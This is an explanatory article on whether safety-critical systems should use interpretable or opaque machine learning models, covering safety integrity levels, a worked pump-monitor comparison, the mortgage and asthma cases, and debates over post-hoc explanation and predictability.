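# Transparency and predictability as criteria for choosing machine learning methods in safety-critical systems

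## The choice between readable and opaque learning methods

Philosophers, engineers and regulators have proposed transparency and predictability as criteria for choosing among machine learning methods, especially where a mistake can injure someone. In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. Engineers call this process training and the resulting rule a model. A model takes inputs, such as sensor readings or the details of a loan application, and returns an output, such as "stop the machine" or "refuse the loan".

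Training methods differ in how easily people can understand the models they produce. A model is interpretable if a suitably trained person can follow its computation from input to output. An opaque model, or black box, is either too complicated for a person to follow or kept secret by its owner. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, summarises a common view that the methods that perform best tend to produce the least interpretable models. If that view is right, a designer who insists on an interpretable model has to accept more errors, some of which may hurt people. The designer has much less reason to accept a black box if the view is wrong.

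### Safety-critical systems and how rarely they may fail

John Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* defines a system as safety-critical if its failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment. Its examples are medical devices, aircraft flight control, weapons and nuclear systems. IEEE's *Safety Critical* adds serious injury to these harms and applies the term to single functions and components as well as whole systems.

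Many of the methods for building safety-critical systems come from chemical plants and oil refineries. According to Gresham College, operators there once worked the valves, switches and pumps by hand and watched thermometers and pressure gauges. Things went wrong when a pipe corroded or a valve stuck, so safety depended largely on reliable parts. Electronics and software later took over much of the protective work. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on these protective control systems working correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets out the general rules for it in its standard IEC 61508.

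That standard's unit of analysis is the safety function, a single protective job such as cutting the power to a motor that runs too hot. Designers analyse the hazards, decide how much to reduce each risk, and assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades that limit how often the function may fail dangerously. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), a paper on protecting particle accelerators, gives the bands below, and the figures in years are calculated from them.

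| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function in continuous operation | The same rate as one failure in | Chance of failure each time, for a function that acts on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

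The last column applies to functions that have to act no more than about once a year. For comparison, *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites targets of 10⁻⁷ failures per flight hour for a whole aircraft, 10⁻⁹ for each of its key components, and 10⁻⁸ per driving hour for road vehicles.

A SIL applies to a safety function, not to a device, as the IEC states in a passage reproduced in Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?* Machine learning papers sometimes use the term more loosely. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, for example, refers to the SIL of a part. Strictly, a neural network cannot be SIL 3 itself. The SIL 3 requirement applies to a function, such as stopping a pump before its bearing burns out, and that function may depend in part on a neural network.

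For software, the rates are targets that nobody can measure directly. Valves wear out at random, so engineers can collect statistics on their failures, but software does not wear out. As Carrone explains, every software fault is systematic. It is a mistake in the specification or design that is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the wrong combination of inputs occurs. Testing long enough to gain high confidence in the rates is impractical, so in practice the SIL determines how rigorous the development process has to be. The IEC takes the same approach in the draft third edition of the standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). It acknowledges that nobody can in general put a probability on systematic failures, but it lets a manufacturer who has met all the requirements claim the target rate. The second edition,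 from 2010, remains in force, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for its successor.

A trained model is software too, and most of its errors are systematic in Carrone's sense. If it gives a wrong output for a certain pair of readings, it will do so every time that pair occurs, unless someone retrains it.

### How four kinds of method reach a decision

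A decision tree is a chain of comparisons. At each branch, the program compares one input with a threshold and takes one of two paths, until it reaches an end point that holds the answer. During training, the algorithm tries many ways of splitting the recorded examples in two, keeps the split that best separates examples with different correct answers, and then repeats this within each group. An inspector can see why the tree gave a certain output by reading the comparisons along one path.

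A Bayesian network is a diagram of which things influence which, with a table of probabilities for each. Suppose that 1 pump in 100 has a worn bearing. A pump with a worn bearing runs hot 80% of the time and shakes hard 70% of the time; for a sound pump the figures are 5% and 2%. Suppose also that heat and shaking are connected only through the bearing. Then among 100,000 pumps, 560 worn ones and 99 sound ones show both symptoms, so a pump with both has about an 85% chance of having a worn bearing. For a pump that is hot but steady, the chance is only about 5%. The designer chooses the probability above which the pump stops. Training fills in the tables from records, and some methods also learn the links of the diagram from data. An engineer who thinks that more than 5% of sound pumps run hot can find that number in the table and dispute it. But MIRI notes that a Bayesian network with hundreds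 of nodes, none of which matches a concept people use, may be no more transparent than a large neural network.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that turns negative values into zero. Training begins with random weights and changes them a little at a time, always in the direction that reduces the error on the examples. Training does not require any individual weight to represent something an engineer would recognise. In a 2005 work that MIRI quotes, Kurd describes the network's behaviour as scattered across its weights and links, with little meaning to an observer.

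Evolutionary methods start with a population of random candidates, which can be lists of numbers, formulas or small programs, and score each one on the task. They discard the poor candidates and make new ones from the rest by random changes and usually also by splicing two candidates together. After many generations, the best candidate becomes the model that the system runs to make decisions. How hard the model is to read depends on what the search produced. Mitchell, also among MIRI's sources, warned in 1998 that evolved programs are often very long and contain irrelevant pieces around the core that performs the task, and that finding this core by hand is sometimes almost impossible.

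### A pump with two possible monitors

Ron Bell, of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a typical protection system. A sensor detects an unsafe condition, such as a machine turning too fast, and signals programmable electronics, which put the machine into a safe state, for instance by cutting the power to its motor. We can compare methods using an invented example of such a system, in which a monitor reads a pump's temperature t and vibration v, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and decides whether to shut the pump down.

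One candidate for the job is a decision tree with two comparisons:

- If t is above 0.7, shut down.
- Otherwise, if v is above 0.9, shut down.
- Otherwise, keep running.

The other candidate is a neural network with two units between its inputs and its output:

- h1 = max(0, t + v − 1)
- h2 = max(0, t − 0.5)
- score = 2·h1 + h2
- Shut down if the score is above 0.4.

"max" picks the larger of the two values in the brackets. The unit h1 stays at zero until the sum of temperature and vibration exceeds 1. The unit h2 responds only to temperature, once it passes the middle of the scale. Four pairs of readings show how the monitors compare.

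| t | v | Tree | h1 | h2 | Score | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | keep running | 0 | 0 | 0 | keep running |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | shut down | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | shut down |
| 0.72 | 0 | shut down | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | keep running |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | keep running | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 | shut down |

At t = 0.72 and v = 0, the tree shuts the pump down because 0.72 is above 0.7. In the network, t + v − 1 is −0.28, so h1 is zero. Since h2 is 0.22, the score is 0.22, which is below 0.4, and the network keeps the pump running. Without vibration, h1 is zero at every temperature on the scale, so the network stops the pump only when t − 0.5 exceeds 0.4, which means t must be above 0.9. The two monitors therefore disagree about a pump without vibration at every temperature above 0.7 and up to 0.9. They also disagree about a pump that is fairly warm and shakes fairly hard. The network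 stops it, but the tree leaves it running because neither reading crosses its own threshold.

The formulas alone don't show which monitor is right, since that depends on how much heat and shaking the pump can stand. But it is easier to find out what the tree will do than what the network will do. Anyone can see the figure 0.7 in the tree and ask the pump's manufacturer whether it is a sensible limit. The network's corresponding limit, 0.9 in the absence of vibration, doesn't appear in its formulas, so an inspector has to derive it. With two units, that takes a minute with pencil and paper, so this network is not really opaque, but one with thousands of units would be.

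### The mortgage case

The best-known comparison of these four families comes from *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's 2014 chapter in the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*. They imagine a bank that uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm never receives the applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when someone submits ten genuine applications that human judges consider equally good, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

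The test with ten applicants shows that something is wrong without anyone inspecting the model, but an auditor still has to find the cause. If the algorithm uses a complicated neural network, or a genetic algorithm produced by directed evolution, Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it may prove nearly impossible to understand why, or even how, it judges applicants by race. A learner built on decision trees or Bayesian networks is, in their words, "much more transparent to programmer inspection". With such a learner, an auditor might discover that the algorithm uses the addresses of people who were born, or used to live, in mostly poor areas, and that address is a proxy for race.

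"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" makes a fairly modest claim about methods. It compares them only by what a programmer can see on inspection, which is one of several senses of transparency. The claim is also hedged, since the neural network is a "complicated" one and inspection "may" let the auditor find the cause. The paper cites a statistics textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman in support and reports no experiment of its own. It doesn't discuss whether the bank would lose accuracy by switching to a tree. It recommends that developers aim for algorithms that are transparent to inspection as well as powerful and scalable, but it doesn't tell designers to use trees.

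Bostrom and Yudkowsky then add predictability as a separate requirement. They want algorithms that take over social functions to be predictable to the people they govern, and compare this with stare decisis, the legal principle that courts follow earlier decisions in like cases. They don't rank the methods again in this argument or say that decision trees provide predictability. Some later summaries nevertheless say that they prefer decision trees because trees satisfy social norms of both transparency and predictability. That claim is stronger than the chapter's and doesn't follow from it. If the bank trained a new decision tree every night on the latest repayment records, an auditor could easily read each morning's tree, but a family saving for a house would still have no idea what rule it would face in a year.

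"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" lists other criteria besides transparency and predictability: responsibility, auditability, incorruptibility, and "a tendency to not make innocent victims scream with helpless frustration". Responsibility is included out of concern that officials, who already hide behind procedures when things go wrong, could avoid blame even more easily by pointing to a machine. Incorruptibility is tied to robustness against manipulation. The paper's example is a vision system that scans airline luggage for bombs, which an adversary might defeat by placing a carefully chosen shape next to a pistol. This is the only safety-critical system the paper uses to illustrate its criteria, and the paper uses it to argue for resistance to attack without requiring that anyone be able to read the model.

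### Carrying the criteria over to physical hazards

Bostrom and Yudkowsky tie the whole list to social functions, meaning work such as lending that came with social requirements when people did it. They treat physical safety separately. Designing a robot arm that avoids crushing people, they write, is "no more morally fraught than designing a flame-retardant sofa", because it brings new programming problems but no new ethical ones. By that standard, the pump monitor raises no new ethical problems either. A rejected borrower can reasonably feel entitled to know the reason, and may be able to challenge it in court, whereas a worker standing next to the pump mostly wants it to stop in time.

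MIRI nevertheless quotes the mortgage passage in its discussion of safety-critical systems, but edits out the applicants and their race, which turns it into a general statement about how hard it is to understand an algorithm's judgments. The description of the methods still applies, since a decision tree is as easy to read in a pump house as in a bank. But the passage's original reason for caring about readability, that applicants might be judged by race, does not carry over.

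Some engineers argued for transparent methods on safety grounds well before the mortgage case. Whitby argued in 1996 that neural networks and genetic algorithms pose worse safety problems than older, rule-based AI, because engineers can test them on a number of cases and know that they work without knowing exactly how. Nusser, whose 2009 work MIRI relies on most, made the argument for safety-related systems, where failures can kill people or harm the environment and wrong decisions often can't be corrected. A black box may be very accurate on the available data, but nobody can feasibly prove that it will do well on every possible combination of inputs. Experts in the field can validate a transparent model before anyone depends on it.

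The strength of this argument depends on how well engineers can catch errors by reading the rules. It looks strong in the pump example. An engineer who knows that the bearing grease breaks down at a temperature of 0.65 will see at a glance that the tree's limit of 0.7 is too high, whereas a test programme might not include a steady pump running at 0.68. But readability does not in itself make a rule more accurate. If the network missed half as many failing bearings as the best tree anyone could train, choosing the tree for its readability would mean more burnt-out pumps and possibly more injured workers, unless engineers corrected enough of the tree's mistakes by inspecting it to make up the difference.

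## What transparency means and what it is for

An engineer can see that the limit of 0.7 in the pump's decision tree is too high only if the manufacturer has shared the tree and it is short enough to read. Writers on machine learning use "transparency" for both conditions, but a model can meet one without the other. For example, a company can keep a short formula secret or publish a neural network that nobody understands.

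### Information, reasons and readable models

ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is the basic AI vocabulary published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It has separate headings for explainability, predictability and transparency, but none for interpretability. A later draft that builds on it, ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), repeats the 2022 standard's definition of transparency: "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders". This information may include the system's limitations, design choices and data sources.

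The draft defines explainability in its own terms as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". It calls a model intrinsically interpretable if the model's own structure shows intelligibly how it reaches a decision.

Suppose the maker of a pump monitor supplies a data sheet with the tested error rate and a warning not to use the monitor on pumps that handle hot oil. That is transparency in the ISO/IEC sense, even if the monitor contains a network whose calculations nobody can follow. If the monitor also displays "stopped: bearing too hot", that message is an explanation, which may or may not be accurate. The model is interpretable only if an engineer can follow the model's own calculation. Someone choosing a learning method most needs to know how the model works inside, and "transparency" from here on means that the people who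 need this information can get it.

Other writers define these terms differently. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) treats explainability and interpretability as synonyms. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, use interpretability for how a model works internally and explainability for why it made a particular decision. In physics, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, reserve explainability for the link between a model's parts and what scientists already know about the subject.

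Official definitions of transparency also vary. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compared seven standards, guidelines and laws, including ISO/IEC 22989 and the European Union's AI Act. No two defined transparency in fully compatible ways. Nearly all called for explanations of individual outputs, but many did not call for developers to disclose a network's weights. A supplier's promise of a "transparent" system therefore means little unless the contract specifies what information the supplier will provide and to whom.

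People need transparency for different reasons, depending on their job. According to ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), it helps a customer judge whether a system suits their situation and an auditor check whether it meets requirements. Developers use it to find and fix faults. Transparency also helps people investigate accidents. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that even if self-driving cars are very reliable, it will be a problem if a vision system fails, the car crashes and nobody can find out why.

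### Three ways to understand a model

People who call a model interpretable may mean different things. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes between understanding the whole model, understanding its parts, and understanding how training produced it.

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every step to the output. Both pump monitors, including the network, pass this test. However, a large model can need only a short calculation for each output, especially if it is a tree, because each decision uses only one path.

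A model is decomposable if a person can state the meaning of every input, parameter and calculation. For example, one branch of a medical decision tree might test whether diastolic blood pressure is over 150. A model is not decomposable if its inputs are obscure, such as an anonymous score that another program computes from twenty sensors. The apparent meaning of a part can also mislead. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Lipton notes that in such a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include facts such as old age. If old people get vaccinated more often and also fall ill more often, a model without age as an input can make the vaccine look harmful.

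Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, even on data that nobody has seen yet. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that the training methods for deep neural networks would work on a new problem. Such a guarantee would be useful at a plant that retrains its monitor every month, although it wouldn't show that the solution is safe. The term's meaning has since shifted, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose calculation from input to output is fully open to scrutiny, regardless of how they were trained. By that definition, any published network would seem to qualify, however large.

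*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) seems wrong to treat the three properties as nested, with every simulatable model also being decomposable and algorithmically transparent. An evolutionary search might produce the formula x₃·x₇ − 2x₁, in which each x is an anonymous sensor score. Anyone can work it out by hand, but its parts mean nothing to an engineer, and a second random search might end with a different formula.

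### A deep tree, a secret formula and a billion weights

Three awkward cases show how far these properties can come apart.

| | Published tree of depth 20 | Secret three-line formula | Published network with a billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider obtain the model? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can a person work through all of it? | No | Its owner can | No |
| Can a person follow one decision? | Yes, in 20 comparisons | Its owner can | No |
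| Does each part have a meaning? | Yes, if the inputs do | Only if the inputs and terms do | Rarely |
| Do people understand the training? | Yes, step by step | Depends on how the owner found it | They know the steps but can't guarantee the result |

A tree in which every path has 20 comparisons has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, end points. An investigator who wants to know why the tree kept one pump running can find out in a minute or so. But an assessor who wants to be sure that no branch keeps a dangerous pump running has to read 1,048,575 comparisons. At one a second, that would take about 36 eight-hour days, and the assessor is unlikely to remember the first week's branches by the end. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about large collections of simple rules, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its trees for this reason.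 Lipton suggests that a deep tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. The pump network with two units, for example, is easier to grasp than this tree.

The secret formula is a black box only to outsiders. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft calls a model a closed box if people can obtain only its outputs, and an opaque box if its workings are not intelligible. Opening a closed box takes no research, and the owner could show the formula to a safety assessor under a confidentiality agreement. That might satisfy the ISO/IEC definition of transparency, since the assessor clearly needs the information and the general public may not.

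Keeping a model's formula secret can still do harm. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. Its score doesn't account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves. Anyone with the formula could see that the score leaves it out, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know.

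The published network, by contrast, is open to inspection but too large to work through by hand. If it uses each weight once, a single output takes a billion multiplications, or almost 32 years at one a second. Whether publication makes it transparent depends on the definition. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* accepts that transparency can simply mean making information available. The AI Standards Hub has published a stricter proposal from a workshop on ISO/IEC standards, under which the information must be meaningful, faithful and understandable. A list of a billion numbers doesn't meet those requirements, but it does let outside researchers experiment on the network's insides, which they can't do with a closed box.

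### Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanations

Developers of opaque models often add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions they should build an interpretable model instead. Her argument starts from the observation that a post-hoc explanation is usually a second, simpler model meant to imitate the first.

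Rudin argues that an explanation cannot imitate a black box perfectly, because a perfect imitation would be a readable version of the original model, and nobody would need the black box. The explanation must therefore be wrong about what the black box does for some inputs.

A model that reproduces another model's outputs may do so for different reasons. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But race is correlated with both age and criminal history in the data, and COMPAS appears to combine its inputs in a way that a linear model can't capture. ProPublica's model could therefore have used race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS did not. Rudin argues that the model could not show whether COMPAS depended on race.

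An explanation may also be correct but leave out too much. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, but it doesn't show what the network does with them. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

Rudin's practical conclusion depends on her last premise, that developers can usually get an interpretable model about as accurate as a black box. If they can, using a black box with an explanation gives engineers two models to debug instead of one, with no real gain in accuracy. For a task where the premise is false, the rest of her argument establishes only that explanations are imperfect, and a developer might reasonably accept that to miss fewer hazards.

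### What 90% agreement shows

An explanation that agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Rudin concludes that people can't trust such an explanation, and therefore can't trust the black box either.

The pump monitors show how misleading such a figure can be. Suppose an engineer uses the tree with two comparisons to explain the network. If the readings are spread evenly over the whole range of temperature and vibration, the two models agree on 83.5% of them. Now suppose that 95% of the readings come from cool, steady pumps, with t and v both below 0.5, and the other 5% are spread evenly over the rest of the range. Both models keep every cool, steady pump running, so agreement rises to 98.9% even though neither model has changed. They still disagree on 22% of the readings from warm or shaking pumps, which are the pumps for which the explanation matters.

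The figure also compares only the models' outputs, which can match even when the reasons for them differ. At t = 0.72 and v = 0.5, both models stop the pump. The tree does so because of the temperature alone, but the network stops a pump at that temperature only if the pump is also vibrating. An engineer who relied on the tree to explain the shutdown would check the cooling and might overlook the bearing.

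But Rudin's conclusion goes too far. Anyone who has both the black box and the model that explains it can run them on the same reading and discard the explanation if the outputs differ, so the 10% of cases where they disagree need not stay hidden. A poor explanation is also not evidence that the black box works badly, which engineers can test separately.

### Replies to Rudin

Some post-hoc explanations come from the network itself rather than from an imitation of it. For example, an engineer can set the vibration reading to zero, run the network again and see that it no longer stops the pump, although this test covers only one reading. Lipton describes another method, which finds the past cases that the network represents most similarly to the present one. Saliency maps usually come from the network's own calculations too, but Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very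 different map.

Two years before Rudin's paper, Lipton defended post-hoc explanation more generally, arguing that human experts are black boxes too. A doctor may reach a diagnosis by one process and explain it by quite another, yet people still find the explanation useful. Developers can explain an opaque model in the same way without making it less accurate, whereas insisting on transparent models might win doctors' trust but prevent improvements in health care. Lipton admits that the comparison is not entirely reassuring. Admissions decisions that institutions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" have often disguised racial or gender discrimination, and developers who optimise explanations to please people could produce similarly misleading ones.

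An opaque model also seems fairly harmless for some uses. Physicists often train a network to reproduce the results of a slow simulation more quickly. Gambhir and colleagues accept an opaque model here if it reproduces the simulation accurately and its users know where it stops being valid. The physicists already understand the simulation, so they can explain the results without interpreting the network. A pump maker with a good physical model of a bearing could use a network in the same way.

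Standards have not settled how faithful an explanation has to be. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft allows an explanation to be either a rationale, which identifies causes that affected a decision, or a justification, which only has to give sufficient grounds for it. If a network stopped a pump mainly because of vibration, a display reading "temperature above limit" could therefore qualify, as long as the temperature was reason enough to stop. The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy", but this compares the outcomes an explanation leads to with the system's actual decisions, so it has the same weakness as the 90% figure.

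Experts may not be much better than laypeople at noticing an unfaithful explanation. Ramachandram and colleagues report a 2023 study by Han and colleagues in which laypeople's trust depended on how accurately an explanation represented the model, while experts' trust depended on how well it matched what they already believed. An engineer who expects bearings to fail from heat might accept "too hot" as an explanation without much thought. Ramachandram and colleagues advise data scientists to prefer interpretable models whenever performance permits, which is close to Rudin's position but allows exceptions.

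### Reading the inside of a neural network

Researchers can also study a network directly, an approach they call mechanistic interpretability. They can record how strongly each unit responds to an input, examine the patterns a layer has learned to detect, and calculate how much a small change in the input would alter the output. In an early example that Lipton describes, Mordvintsev and colleagues altered images to make chosen units respond more strongly. Dog faces appeared throughout the images, probably because the network had trained on many photographs of animals.

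In June 2026, Gambhir and colleagues judged that inspections of this kind were still often qualitative and visual, and that their results were difficult to relate to physically meaningful features. An engineer might find, for instance, that one unit responds to a certain pattern in a pump's vibration signal. Unless the engineer can match the pattern to something like a cracked bearing, the finding doesn't help much in deciding whether to rely on the network.

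Gambhir and colleagues describe AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, as extremely difficult to interpret. Part of what people do understand about it comes from its design, which builds in the fact that parts of a protein that lie close together tend to have related histories of mutation. Rudin and colleagues also favour building in readability from the start, for example with image networks that work by comparing a new case with earlier ones. In 2021 they wrote that one of the field's unsolved challenges was to separate a network's concepts completely, so that people can tell which part handles which concept.

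With a small tree, an assessor can be sure of having seen every rule the model can apply, but none of these methods gives that assurance.

### The asthma rule

A case from medicine shows why that assurance can matter. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that predicted a patient's probability of dying from pneumonia. As Lipton recounts, it gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. This pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment and more of them survived as a result. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed treatment most urgently, patients with asthma would have received less of the care that was keeping them alive.

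An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Developers usually test a model on records from the same source as the training data. In those records the patients with asthma had already had the extra treatment, so the predictions of low risk would have looked correct. Someone noticed the pattern because it was in a form that people could read. An earlier project, in the 1990s, used a program that learned if-then rules from patient records. One of these rules was that asthma lowers a patient's risk, and anyone with medical knowledge who read it would know that something was wrong. The readable model that Caruana and colleagues built for the 2015 paper later recovered the same pattern.

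A doctor could have found the same thing in a black-box model by switching asthma on and off in a patient's record and comparing the predictions, but would first have had to suspect a problem with how the model used asthma. Someone who reads a model's rules sees all of them, including the ones nobody had thought to question.

Maintenance records can mislead a model in the same way. If a plant inspects its oldest pumps every week, they may break down less often than the new ones, and a model could learn that age makes a pump safer. A manager who used the model to choose which pumps to inspect would then stop inspecting the old ones.

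### Do people notice a readable model's mistakes?

We can't tell from one success how often readers catch such errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. Some had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same in all groups for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

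In the first experiment, each participant practised on ten apartments and then assessed twelve more. For each of the twelve, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The models added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they greatly overpriced the last apartment, an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers examined how far participants' own estimates for this apartment departed from the model's prediction.

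People who could see the weights of the two-input model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, so readability helped them simulate it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-input model with hidden weights, although people would have done better on average by accepting the predictions. On the overpriced apartment, people who could see the weights corrected the model's error less than people who could not. The table gives the results for this apartment in all four experiments. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if seeing the weights had no effect.

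| Experiment | Participants | Main change from the first experiment | Did people who saw the weights correct the error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference (p = 0.847) |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's prediction first | Yes (p < 0.001) |
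| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message also pointed out the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the weights gave people too much to look at, so they didn't notice how strange the apartment was. The effect of the warning fits this explanation, as does an unplanned analysis in which people who saw all eight weights were worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices. But a smaller model does not always help. In another experiment, *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected how well people could pick out the more accurate of two models.

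The participants were laypeople pricing apartments with a linear model, and engineers with a decision tree might do better. Readable weights also helped the researchers design the study, even though they distracted participants who were judging one apartment at a time. The researchers knew which apartments the model would misprice because they had seen its large weight for bathrooms, and they remark that this kind of analysis would have been more difficult with a black box.

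An engineer reviewing a pump monitor before installation is in much the same position as the researchers, while an operator responding to an alarm in the middle of the night is more like the participants. For people in the operator's position, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest a warning when a case looks unusual, and perhaps asking for the person's own judgment before showing the model's. They also suggest showing the model's internals only on request.

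## What predictability means and how it can be proved

An operator working next to a pump may never read the monitor's rules but needs to know what the monitor will do. Engineers use "predictable" for at least five properties that help with this, and a system can have some without the others. The table compares a small decision tree, a frozen neural network (one whose weights no longer change after training), and a network that keeps learning in use.

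| Sense of predictability | Small decision tree | Frozen network | Network that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same input gives the same output | Yes | Yes, apart from rounding differences between computers | Only until the next update |
| A person can foretell the output for a particular input | Yes, by following the branches | Rarely, without running it | Rarely, and the answer may change |
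| Outputs stay within a proved bound for a whole range of inputs | Yes, from the thresholds | Yes, if someone can find a proof | Only in the version that someone verified |
| Someone knows how often it fails | After enough testing | After enough testing | Test results apply to an earlier version |
| Behaviour stays much the same after retraining | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed, and retraining never stops |

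Repeatable behaviour is easy to get, but it doesn't make a system safe, because the mistakes repeat too. It does help investigators, who can feed in the recorded readings and reproduce the failure.

The tree has the advantage in foresight and proved bounds. A computer can easily check even a tree with a million end points, because each end point covers a simple range of readings. But engineers have to estimate the tree's failure rate by testing, as they do for a network, and retraining can change the tree abruptly. If temperature and vibration separate the recorded failures almost equally well, a few new records can change which one training chooses for the top comparison, and then every comparison below it may change too. Of the five meanings of predictability, stability after retraining is probably the closest to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind when they compared algorithms with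 courts that follow precedent.

Developers can try to limit how much a learning system changes. *InTAct* (2025), a method for networks that learn new tasks over time, calculates exact bounds on how far a single layer's outputs drift during further training. Later layers can magnify a small drift, so these bounds do not by themselves limit how much the network's decisions change.

### Readable programs that are hard to predict

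Transparency often helps people predict what a system will do, but either property can occur without the other. For example, a program might take a whole number and halve it if it is even, or multiply it by three and add one if it is odd. The program repeats this until it reaches 1, then reports the number of steps. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps and starting from 28 takes 18, but starting from 27 takes 111, and the number climbs to 9,232 on the way.

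Anyone can read this program in a few seconds, but few people could guess the result for 27 without running it. Each step is trivial, but the repetition makes the result hard to predict. The pump's decision tree is easier to predict because it makes at most two comparisons and never loops.

An opaque model can also behave predictably. The collision-avoidance networks described below have 300 hidden units each, and nobody can read a rule for flying from their weights. Yet researchers have proved that 42 of them will never report "clear of conflict" in a defined set of situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. An engineer who has the proof can rely on this without understanding how the networks compute their outputs.

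### Deep Blue and predictions about results

Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its programmers could predict the result of its actions but not the actions themselves. They could not store a good move for every position, because there are far too many positions. If they had relied on their own judgment of which moves were good, the machine would have played no better than they did, well below Kasparov's level.

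A chess program's developers designed it to work out where possible moves might lead. This meant giving up the ability to predict how it would respond to a particular attack on its king. They still had good grounds to expect it to win, because it chose moves by looking for positions that led towards a win, and it could do this more accurately than they could.

Such a prediction is enough for safety only if the predicted result covers everything that matters. In chess it does, because the rules define winning and no legal move injures anyone. Suppose instead that a program decides which of twenty pumps to run so that a tank never overflows. Engineers with good evidence that the water will stay below the brim don't need to know which pump will start next, unless a mechanic is working inside one. Then they need to know whether that pump will start, or lock it out by separate means.

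The prediction also has to be reliable enough for the harm at stake. Deep Blue won its 1997 match with two wins, three draws and one loss. A safety function that failed one time in six would not meet even SIL 1, which allows at most one failure in ten demands.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky take the idea to an extreme by imagining an engineer who does not know how a new airplane will fly, or whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but who promises that the design is "very, very safe". They think it is hard to see what other guarantee could exist for a general AI that works on problems nobody foresaw. They ask for a trustworthy assurance, meaning a procedure that declares the system safe only if it is.

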